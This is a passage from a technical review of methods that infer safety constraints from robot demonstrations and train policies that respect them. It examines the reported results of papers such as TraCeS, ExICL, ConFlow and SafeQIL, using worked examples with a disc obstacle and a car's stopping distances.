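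Peng and Billard also re-examined a claim by Anwar and colleagues that their method learns better constraints than a plain classifier, which was based on the rewards of the trained policies. In a rerun of the HalfCheetah experiment, the two learned constraints overlapped equally well with the true one. The classifier outputs about 0.5 in states that both the policy and the expert visit. During policy training, this counted as a small violation at every step, so the penalty kept rising. When Peng and Billard counted only outputs below 0.2 as violations, the policy's reward rose to match that of Anwar and colleagues' method. A policy may therefore perform poorly because of how its training uses the classifier's outputs, even if the learned constraint is as good as another method's.

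### Using distance to find reliable violations

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, dropped the assumption about $f$, which they considered unrealistic for many environments. Their method labels a generated state as forbidden only if its average distance to the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold $d_r$. It then trains a classifier on the forbidden states and the demonstrations, leaving out the doubtful states in between. If the expert stays close to the boundary, leaving these states out creates a gap next to the boundary, so the method also adds the state from each generated run closest to those already labelled.

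Whether the labels are correct now depends on the threshold $d_r$. On the straight line through the disc, a point at $(x,0)$ in the left half is $0.2x$ from the expert's route. A threshold of 0.8 labels exactly the part inside the disc, from $x=4$ to $x=6$, as forbidden. A lower threshold also labels permitted floor, and a threshold of 0.9 misses half of the forbidden stretch. But one has to know the size of the disc to know that 0.8 is right. Peng and Billard say that choosing the threshold can be tricky, and that such a choice is hard to avoid because infinitely many constraints fit the data. For HalfCheetah, they set it by guessing that about 80 per cent of the states an unconstrained policy visits are forbidden.

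In one test, the robot had to learn a user's speed limits from 30 demonstrations. The learned limits had an intersection over union of 0.87 with the true ones, compared with 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The resulting policies broke the limits in 3.5 per cent of steps, compared with 28.1 per cent for Anwar and colleagues' method. These figures are averages over eight training runs.

The results were less accurate in a task where the end of a robot arm had to move in three dimensions around tall cylinders, with ten demonstrations. The method found 94.2 per cent of the forbidden space, but only 47.6 per cent of what it forbade was really forbidden (its precision), so the learned obstacles were about twice as large as the real ones. The trained policy entered the real obstacles in only 0.47 per cent of steps, no doubt partly because it stayed so far from them. A faster variant, which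 steers the robot around the learned region with a formula instead of training a policy, found 99.9 per cent of the forbidden space with a precision of 42.1 per cent. Someone who only wants a careful robot may accept this, but an explanation based on the learned region would be wrong about roughly half of what it rules out.

The filter in this version may also let in some safe runs. It keeps a run if $1-\delta$ times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward, which is meant to require a clear improvement. But in the cylinder task, the reward is minus the path length and $\delta$ is 0.03. Because the reward is negative, the printed rule accepts paths up to 3 per cent longer than the demonstration, and nothing suggests that such paths are unsafe.

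### One bad step in a long run

Even if a run certainly contains a violation, most of its steps may be harmless. The straight line to the goal is 10 units long and only 2 of them are inside the disc, so labelling the whole line as forbidden gets 80 per cent of the labels wrong. If an arm brushes its obstacle in one step out of 200, the same method would produce 199 wrong labels. Chou and colleagues' integer program avoids the problem by requiring only that at least one cell on the path is forbidden, but it often can't identify which one.

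Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, spread the blame by comparing many runs. They start from runs that a person or a monitoring system has accepted or rejected as a whole. A network reads each run step by step and gives every step $t$ a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run has not violated the constraint:

$$P(\text{no violation up to step }T)=q_0\,q_1\cdots q_T .$$

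Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. Suppose a rejected run of four steps gets the factors 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 1. The product is about 0.05, and nearly all of the drop comes from the third step. A step that is also common in accepted runs has to keep a factor close to 1, or the network would predict that those runs are unacceptable too. Since no factor exceeds 1, later good behaviour can't undo a violation. Labels for parts of a run help locate the violation. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation occurred somewhere in steps 21 to 40.

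In 12 simulated tasks, policies trained with these factors learned to satisfy constraints although the program was given neither the cost of a violation nor the permitted total. At least 90 per cent of runs had to be acceptable, so this is a soft constraint in the earlier sense. Low and colleagues also caution that the factors, though useful for training, need not match the true cost of each step.

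Low and colleagues' labels come from someone who can recognise a violation, a source that is missing when all the recordings are safe. One could instead count demonstrations as accepted and generated runs that score better on the task objective as rejected, though Low and colleagues did not test this. This would only partly work in the disc example, because every straight-line run passes through both $(3,0)$ and $(5,0)$ and the expert passes through neither, so the factors could identify either point as the reason for rejection. A demonstration of another task that passes through $(3,0)$ would show that this point is safe.

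### Doomed but not yet in violation

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs two seconds to stop and covers

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{10^2}{2\cdot 5}=10\text{ metres}$$

in that time. Eight metres from the wall it hasn't hit anything, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. If the constraint is "never touch the wall", a label that marks this moment as a violation is false.

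In control theory, the states in which the car has hit the wall are the *failure set*. Together with the states from which it can no longer avoid hitting the wall, they form the *backward reachable tube*. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that the two sets can't be distinguished from safe demonstrations. An expert who avoids the wall must also avoid every state from which a crash is certain, and avoiding all those states ensures that the car never hits the wall. A rule against entering either set therefore has the same best policies. The argument requires runs long enough for the crash to happen, since a recording that stops one second earlier could include a state from which a crash is certain without showing the crash.

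A second theorem says that an ideal version of the adversarial game recovers the tube exactly. The learner compares how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit each state. The theorem assumes that both behave randomly enough to visit every state open to them. The expert's frequency is then zero inside the tube and positive everywhere else, so a classifier perfectly separates the tube from the other states after one round. Real experts don't go everywhere they are allowed to, so the paper suggests combining demonstrations from many tasks to cover more states. If coverage is poor, the learner may also forbid safe states.

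The argument also has a gap when wind or other disturbances affect the robot. The paper defines the tube by the worst possible disturbance, but its proof treats failure as certain from every state in the tube. An expert facing milder disturbances could pass through some of those states without failing.

The experiment used a simulated car that had to avoid a disc of radius 1. One version could change its speed and direction quickly and the other could not. For each version, the researchers trained experts on about 200 start-goal pairs and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on the demonstrations. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned region was close to the disc for the agile car and clearly larger for the sluggish car, like the corresponding tubes. The evidence for this match is mostly visual, because the published scores compare the learned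 region with the disc rather than the tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the limited number of tasks.

For explanations, this means that a learned formula may mix a rule with the physics of one machine. "Always at least $v^2/10$ metres from the wall" describes the driver's behaviour correctly, but the driver's rule is only "never touch the wall", and the extra distance is what the brakes require. The result can be worse if the user's list of predicates includes distance but not speed. Recordings from a road where everyone drives at 10 m/s would support "always at least 10 metres from the wall", which forbids parking next to it. The tube does make a better alarm, though. At 10 m/s and eight metres from the wall, the rule about touching still has a robustness of 8, while the rule about stopping distance has already failed.

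The physics matters most when someone moves the constraint to another car. Here are the stopping distances for three sets of brakes:

| Speed | Brakes of 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² (the recorded car) | 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m | 1.25 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| 20 m/s | 80 m | 40 m | 20 m |

A car with the better brakes could safely drive at 10 m/s until it is 5 metres from the wall, but the learned constraint makes it start braking at 10 metres. A car with the worse brakes needs to start braking at 20 metres. A monitor that checks only the current state will accept this car at 15 metres, when a crash is already certain. A planner that looks ahead will start braking at 20 metres, because otherwise the car can't satisfy the learned constraint all the way to the wall. The paper warns that such a planner will be too cautious, which can happen with more complicated dynamics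 but doesn't in this example.

For future work, the researchers suggest recovering the wall itself by learning a constraint from each of several differently built robots and forbidding only what all of the constraints forbid. With the three cars in the table, this would give the tube of the car with the best brakes, so the result would still include some of the physics.

Counterfactual KKT may still produce this kind of label. In theory, a run that ends with a doomed car should score minus infinity and be rejected. But the program learns to score endings from demonstrations that contain no doomed cars, so it may credit a car speeding towards the wall for its good progress and keep the run as a negative example.

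### Returning several constraints

Even when the labels are correct, many constraints fit them, as the disc and the bonus at $(5,1)$ showed. Most methods use a preference to choose one, such as a preference for the smallest forbidden region. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ExICL, which returns a set of candidate constraints and lets the user choose.

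To build such a set, a program has to check many constraints, and training a new policy for each would take too long. ExICL trains a diffusion model once, on recordings from both experts and worse policies. A diffusion model generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To check a constraint $c$, ExICL nudges each step towards high reward and low cost, so that it samples approximately from

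$$\tilde p(\tau)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the model's original distribution over trajectories and $\lambda$ is the weight on violations. If the generated trajectories match the expert's, the constraint joins the set. If they don't, ExICL adjusts the constraint and tries again. An extra term in the training loss rewards each new constraint for giving different values from those already found, and another keeps it from forbidding too much.

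Zhao and colleagues tested the accuracy of individual constraints in three simulated mazes and on three robots. In the mazes, they used the constraint that forbade the least. ExICL's average cost per run was at most 0.01 in every maze, compared with 0.02, 1.20 and 0.14 for ICSDICE. On HalfCheetah, ExICL earned a reward of 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. On the walker, the rewards were 1,862 and 1,587, and on the ant the two methods earned about the same.

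These results show that the set contains at least one good constraint, but they show little about the rest of it. To measure variety, Zhao and colleagues compared the costs that different constraints assign to the same trajectories. The costs varied more with ExICL than with adding random noise to a learned constraint or restarting the training from random weights. But two constraints can assign very different costs and still forbid the same places. It would be more useful to know whether the set contains the true constraint, and how often its constraints differ on whether a route the robot might take is allowed.

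Such disagreements show what to find out next. Suppose the set for the disc contains "never in the disc" and "never below $y=0$". A robot that only drives over the top can obey both. If it has to go underneath, someone needs to find out which one is right. A single new observation is enough if it comes from a place that one constraint allows and the other forbids.

### Choosing the next demonstration

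Sometimes the robot can make the observation itself. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) covers tasks that require touching objects, where one recorded movement can fit several kinds of constraint. A short pull on a handle, for instance, looks much the same on a sliding drawer as on a hinged door. People who know a task well also tend to make fewer contacts that reveal the constraint. The robot therefore computes which small exploratory movements would best distinguish the candidate constraints, then makes those movements. Such exploration is reasonable with a drawer but not with an obstacle that the robot must never touch.

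In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) instead ask the expert for another safe demonstration and choose where it starts and ends. Their method uses the KKT conditions to find the points where a demonstration reaches the constraint boundary. At those points, the constraint function is zero, and the demonstration also shows the direction in which the function increases. The method fits a *Gaussian process* to this data, which is a probability distribution over functions that is narrow near the data and wide far from it.

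Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw several possible constraint functions from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each, find the point where the process is most uncertain.
3. Place a start and a goal on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest safe route between them should bend around the boundary there.
4. Ask the expert for that route and add it to the data.

For the disc, the recordings over the top show where the rim is near $(5,1)$ but not near $(5,-1)$. The program might then request a route from $(4,-0.9)$ to $(6,-0.9)$. The direct line would cut through the bottom of the disc, so the expert dips below the line and follows the rim near $(5,-1)$. If the expert drives straight across instead, the region doesn't extend that far down. Either route resolves the uncertainty without a violation.

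The boundary may bulge outwards or inwards at the doubtful point, so the program tries one pair of points for each case. The points themselves may not be permitted. The settings require most of them to have at least a 55 per cent probability of being permitted, but require only 30 per cent for one. A forbidden point does little harm in a simulation, but someone should check the proposed starting point before a real robot uses it.

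Qiu and colleagues compared the method with choosing start and goal at random, and measured how many sampled points each method classified correctly as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated robot | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
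| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The error for the quadcopter fell from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. Most of the difference was close to the boundaries, where a robot taking the shortest path will travel. The method also made fewer errors on a real robot arm with seven joints, but the researchers give no accuracy figure for that test. They set the number of iterations to three, which by their published algorithm means an initial set of demonstrations and two rounds of requests. They report accuracy by iteration rather than by the total number of demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much of an expert's time the method saves.

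### Asking about a run

A person can also judge a run that no robot has carried out. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses such judgments to learn temporal-logic formulas. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis. It then picks an alternative from the list and computes a run that one of the two formulas allows and the other forbids. The user says only whether the run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, and usually many others on the list. If no such run exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the alternative without querying the user.

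To choose between "never in the disc" and "never below $y=0$", the program could show the user the route underneath the disc. It could also show the straight line through the disc's centre, which would be a true negative example that nobody had to drive.

In Roy and Huang's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the program considers a formula that only requires a delivery some time after every pickup. It shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which the user rejects. With a hint from the user that a delivery must follow a pickup, the program found the full rule after 16 labelled runs, including two at the start. Without the hint it needed 20.

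The main tests used 36 formulas, 20 over arbitrary sequences of events and 16 in small simulated worlds, with five repetitions each. Every test began with ten random runs, and a program that knew the correct formula took the user's role. When the learner compared its hypothesis with all rivals, it found the correct formula or an equivalent one in all 180 tests. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled runs for arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in the simulated worlds, including the initial ten. The largest formulas, which had up to 5.1 million candidates, needed an average of 20.9.

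Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that stops when none of the three top-ranked rivals produces a question. With rivals ordered by size, it found the correct formula in only 40 of the 80 tests in simulated worlds, because equivalent versions of the hypothesis often filled all three places. Random testing seldom revealed these errors. Across four ways of ordering the rivals, the shortcut left 135 wrong formulas in these worlds, of which 60 random runs exposed only three and 300 runs exposed only 21. The formulas that passed were wrong on at most about 0.2 per cent of random runs, so a random sample is unlikely to expose the error, just as ordinary recordings are unlikely to show a rare violation. A search for a run on which two formulas disagree doesn't depend on how common such runs are.

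Whether two rules are equivalent depends on which runs are possible. In a simulated taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent, because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up. For the car with 10 metres of stopping distance, "never touch the wall" and "never get too close to stop" are also equivalent. Every complete run of that car satisfies both rules or breaks both, so the program would never ask the user about the difference. A user who plans to transfer the rule to another car has to include that car's runs in the set of possible runs.

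The program's user must set a maximum formula size, which in the tests was always one more than the size of the correct formula. In one test, raising the limit to nine symbols produced 31 million candidates and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. When the program used wrong hints to narrow the list of candidates, it found the correct formula in only 54 to 74 per cent of the tests. Wrong hints did no harm when they only changed the order of the candidates.

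A wrong answer about a run is more serious, because the program deletes every formula that contradicts it, including the correct one. The simulated user never made such a mistake. Roy and Huang leave unreliable answers and tests with real people to future work.

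## Training policies to respect the constraint

The simplest way to train a policy from safe runs is to penalise it for deviating from them. Suppose two policies imitate the expert that drives over the top of the disc, through $(5,1)$. One passes through $(5,1.1)$ and the other through $(5,0.9)$. Both have a squared error of 0.01 at that point, but only the second enters the disc. Imitation can also violate the constraint by averaging safe demonstrations. If half of them go over the disc and half go under it, the single path with the smallest average squared error runs midway between them, through the centre of the disc.

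Someone who knows or has inferred the constraint can add a second term to the loss, such as $\max\{0,\,1-\text{distance to }(5,0)\}$. The loss of the path through $(5,1.1)$ stays at 0.01, while the loss of the path through $(5,0.9)$ rises to 0.11. The new term and its slope are both zero on runs that stay outside the disc, so the policy still learns nothing about the disc from those runs. Training therefore needs negative examples, runs that break the constraint, for the term to have any effect.

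### Searching for inputs that break a formula

An early method for finding such runs starts from a temporal-logic formula that a person writes down. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a network that receives the starting positions of the gripper and the objects and produces a movement. Its loss is

$$L=L_d+\eta\,L_c ,$$

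where $L_d$ is the average squared distance from the demonstration, $L_c$ measures how badly the movement violates the formula, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. $L_c$ is like robustness with the sign reversed, except that it is 0 for every movement that satisfies the formula, however large the margin. Innes and Ramamoorthy smooth it so that training can follow its slope.

With this loss alone, the network learns to satisfy the formula only for the starting positions in the demonstrations. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore add a search for nearby positions that cause trouble:

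1. Take the starting positions from a demonstration and shift each number at random by less than $\varepsilon$.
2. Calculate the network's movement for these positions and how close it comes to violating the formula.
3. Adjust the positions to bring the movement closer to a violation, without shifting any number by more than $\varepsilon$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
4. Update the network to reduce the imitation loss for the original positions plus the constraint loss for the shifted ones.

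In the disc example, the search could move the disc up by 0.01, so that a path along the old rim now enters it. The update then pushes the path outwards. The search looks for positions that are as likely as possible to cause a violation, but as published it may not find the worst one. The loss it minimises for a single condition reaches zero as soon as the movement violates that condition, so minimising it does little to find a deeper violation.

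Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the method on curves in a unit square, with 100 demonstrations per task and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The table gives the average constraint loss for 20 new sets of starting positions.

| Requirement | Imitation only | Formula, without search | Formula, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two points | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
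| Stay between two heights | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Stay below a speed limit | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the formula. The search made a large difference only for the height limits. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest this is because the training demonstrations seldom crossed those limits, so the network had few violations to learn from without the search. If so, the search helps most with constraints that demonstrations rarely violate.

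These losses are averages, although the aim was to satisfy the formula in the worst case. In the first task, the squared distance to the object had to be at least 0.1, so the loss for one run is at most 0.1, ignoring smoothing, even if the path goes through the object's centre. An average of 0.0192 over 20 runs gives a total of 0.384, so at least four runs, or a fifth of the test movements, still came too close. Measuring the worst case would require running the search on the test positions too and reporting the largest loss.

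The method also worked on a real PR-2 robot that poured rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The person demonstrating the task by remote control kept tipping the cup too early, so the researchers added the rule "don't tip the cup until it is close to the container". The constraint loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038, partly because the robot brought the cup to the container sooner. This satisfies the rule and stays closer to the demonstration than holding the cup level for longer.

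Later work also varies the starting conditions. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) draws new starting states at random for every update, which covers more states but doesn't single out the dangerous ones. Test procedures can also hide failures. *TGPO* (2025), which trains policies on temporal-logic tasks, gives each baseline ten attempts from every starting state and counts only the attempt with the highest robustness. A policy that fails half the time, independently on each attempt, would pass this test 99.9 per cent of the time. The test is reasonable if a planner can compare ten runs in simulation before the robot moves, but not if the robot has only one try.

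### Retraining a policy on its failures

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, repair a trained policy. They first search for conditions in which it fails, such as an unusual starting speed or a heavier cart. Bayesian optimisation makes this search efficient by fitting a Gaussian process to the safety scores of previous runs and using it to choose the conditions most likely to produce a new lowest score. After finding a failure, the program excludes nearby conditions from the search so that it finds different failures.

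The program then finds the first state in each failed run where the policy's action breaks the safety rule. It trains a second policy from the states just before that point, with a penalty for violations, and nudges the original policy towards the second policy's actions in those states. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta chose not to let the second policy take over in dangerous states, because the original policy would then never learn a more rewarding way around them.

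They compared this repair with three ways of training a new policy. The table shows how many failures a search found with a budget of 200 runs. The figures for the original policy are rounded averages over 20 searches.

| Policy | Cart with pole | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174 | 80 | 41 | 41 |
| New, with a penalty for violations | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
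| New, trained only on failures | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
| New, trained on ordinary runs and failures | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Original, repaired | 0 | 89 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty alone didn't help, because the new policy never encountered the unusual conditions during training. Training only on failures made the walker much worse, because it no longer learned to walk in ordinary conditions. The repaired policies did best and needed a quarter to a half as many training steps as the mixture of ordinary and failed runs. The pendulum result is unclear, because the published table lists 89 failures for the repaired policy, while the text reports none.

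If the 200 runs had been independent random draws, finding no failures would put an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the failure rate. A targeted search is more likely to find a failure, but finding none gives no such bound. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta also note that their method offers no formal guarantee and can't handle rules about the order of events.

### Learning from collisions without copying them

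A recorded collision shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations will also imitate any collisions that are simply added to them. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that mixing in failures this way can destabilise training, and selects only failures that complement the successful runs.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, use collisions only to estimate how promising each action is. The policy imitates only the successful runs and weights each step by $e^{A}$, where the advantage $A$ is how much better the action is than usual in that state. An advantage of 1 gives a weight of 2.72, and an advantage of −1 gives 0.37. If a successful run passed close to an obstacle where other runs crashed, the collisions lower the estimated value of that step, and the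 policy copies it less.

They trained on simulated runs in one room and tested on 50 routes in each of three rooms:

| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Weighted imitation, successful runs only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Weighted imitation, collisions mixed in | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Collisions used only to estimate values | 85.3% | 10.9% |

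Mixing in the collisions made the policy worse than leaving them out. Using them only for the value estimates reduced collisions by 1.4 percentage points compared with the same algorithm without them, a small gain given standard deviations of about 1.6 to 2.7 points.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ConFlow*, instead correct each colliding example before the network learns from it. They use *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn a random trajectory $x_0$ into one that resembles a recorded trajectory $x_1$. At each point $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ between the two, the network learns to move in the direction $x_1-x_0$. If $x_1$ contains a collision, ConFlow changes this direction to

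$$x_1-x_0+\lambda\,\nabla C(x_t),$$

where $C$ rises with the distance between two robots, so its gradient pushes them apart. With the published settings, the push (before smoothing along the path) is at 95 per cent of its maximum when the robots are in the same place, 50 per cent at the minimum permitted distance of 0.3, and 5 per cent at a distance of 0.6. Safe trajectories get no push, so the network can still learn to pass close by when that is safe.

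In the test, two simulated robots had to swap places. About 30 per cent of the 10,000 training trajectories contained a collision. Chen and colleagues then generated 256 trajectories with each trained network:

| Method | Training data | Collision rate | Colliding trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | safe only | 0.031 | 8 |
| Ordinary flow matching | safe and colliding | 0.055 | 14 |
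| ConFlow | safe only | 0.043 | 11 |
| ConFlow | safe and colliding | 0.016 | 4 |

Colliding examples again hurt the method that copies them and helped the one that corrects them. But these figures come from a single run, and a two-sided Fisher's exact test of 4 against 11 collisions gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the benefit could be due to chance.

Removing those examples also switches off the correction, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters. ConFlow normally starts from smooth random trajectories that already have the right endpoints. When Chen and colleagues replaced these with ordinary random noise, as in standard flow matching, the collision rate was 0.029, still about half that of ordinary flow matching on the mixed data. This suggests that the correction itself helps. When they also steered the robots apart while generating trajectories, ConFlow's collision rate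 was 0.004 with or without colliding examples.

ConFlow needs the function $C$ from the start, both to detect collisions and to calculate the push. An inferred constraint could replace $C$, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Human demonstrations and lost reward

SafeQIL, the algorithm by Papadopoulos and Vouros, doesn't need the constraint. The agent practises in a simulator and sees the task reward but not the cost of violations. A second network estimates the probability $\varphi$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent's reward is then roughly

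$$\varphi\,r+(1-\varphi)\log\varphi ,$$

where $r$ is the task reward. In a state with $\varphi=0.99$ this is almost exactly the task reward, but at $\varphi=0.01$ it is a penalty of about 4.6. SafeQIL also limits the value of an unfamiliar state by comparing it with a similar demonstrated one.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. They compared SafeQIL with an unconstrained agent and with VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost of violations per episode.

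| Task | Human | Unconstrained | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

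SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task, but it also lost a lot of reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe this as trading reward for safety. On three of the four tasks, however, people earned more reward than SafeQIL without any violations, which suggests that much of the loss was avoidable.

Tests of SafeQIL's components on the first task gave mixed results. Without the direct limit on unfamiliar states, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but it varied much more between the three training runs. Without the term that ties the agent's values to the demonstrations, the cost fell to 8.4, but the reward also fell, to −3.7. An agent that hardly attempts the task commits few violations, so a low cost means little unless the reward is reasonable too.

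More demonstrations generally made the results worse. With eight times as many demonstrations on the first task, SafeQIL's cost plus one standard deviation was slightly above that of the unconstrained agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so that similar situations led to different actions. If so, it may help to record several routes deliberately and give the program a label for the route each demonstration follows.

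### Barrier functions from an inferred constraint

Another approach keeps the original controller and corrects its actions only when they become dangerous. A *control barrier function* $B$ is at least 0 in the states where the robot should stay and negative elsewhere. In every state, the robot must have an action that keeps $\dot B\ge-\alpha(B)$, where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$. This condition limits how fast $B$ can fall, and the limit $\alpha(B)$ shrinks to 0 at the boundary, so a robot that starts inside can stay inside.

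For the disc, $B$ could be the distance to the centre minus 1, with $\alpha(B)=B$. The robot may then approach the rim at up to 0.5 units per second when it is 0.5 units away, but at only 0.1 units per second when it is 0.1 units away. A *safety filter* picks the permitted action closest to the one the original controller outputs, so it changes nothing on open floor.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* derives such a function when the constraint is unknown. The method first infers the constraint with a version of Kim and colleagues' game, then uses it to label new simulated runs and trains a neural network as the barrier function. The inferred constraint may include states in which a crash is already unavoidable, which is an advantage here because a filter has to keep the robot out of those states as well.

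The researchers compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that collided or entered a forbidden state, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Simulated system | Inferred constraint | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a disc | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
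| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car with limited steering | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

On the first three systems, training with the inferred constraint worked nearly as well as training with the true labels. On the disc task, ROCBF never collided but hardly ever reached the goal. The quadrotor collided about eleven times as often when trained with the inferred constraint as when trained with the true labels. A shortcut that speeds up training caused some of the extra collisions, and without it the collision rate was 9.3 per cent.

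The results also depend heavily on the threshold above which the learned constraint counts a state as unsafe. The researchers set it to between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the system, and suggest trying several values on validation data. But choosing the value that leads to the fewest collisions requires recognising collisions, which is difficult if the constraint is unknown.

### Real and simulated failures

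These methods protect mainly against violations like those they find or receive in training. Innes and Ramamoorthy's search moves each object by at most 0.01, so it doesn't test larger moves. ConFlow's training data contained collisions between robots but no fixed obstacles. When Chen and colleagues added an obstacle in the test, they had to steer the trajectories away from it during generation, and 3.5 per cent of them still hit it.

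Collecting a wider range of failures on a real robot would be expensive and dangerous. In the navigation study by Wang and colleagues, a tenth of the 200,000 training steps came from runs that ended in a collision. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, so the data must include at least 100 crashes. SafeQIL's agent also violates the constraint during training. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues point out that data from potentially unsafe policies can be hard or dangerous to collect on real systems. Their constraint learner does not need such data, yet it led to fewer violations than ICSDICE, which does.

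The drawback is a greater reliance on the model of the robot. If the model produces false violations, the policy becomes too cautious, and if it misses real ones, the policy is not protected against them.

A policy can also learn the wrong behaviour from a simulator that labels every run correctly. If the simulated car has better brakes than the real one, the policy learns to start braking too late for the real car.

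Simulated failures can still be useful on real robots. Wang and colleagues trained their navigation policy entirely in simulation, then tried it on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. The policy completed the routes they show without a collision, while the policies trained with other methods crashed or got stuck. They don't report the number of runs, so the policy's collision rate on real robots is unknown.
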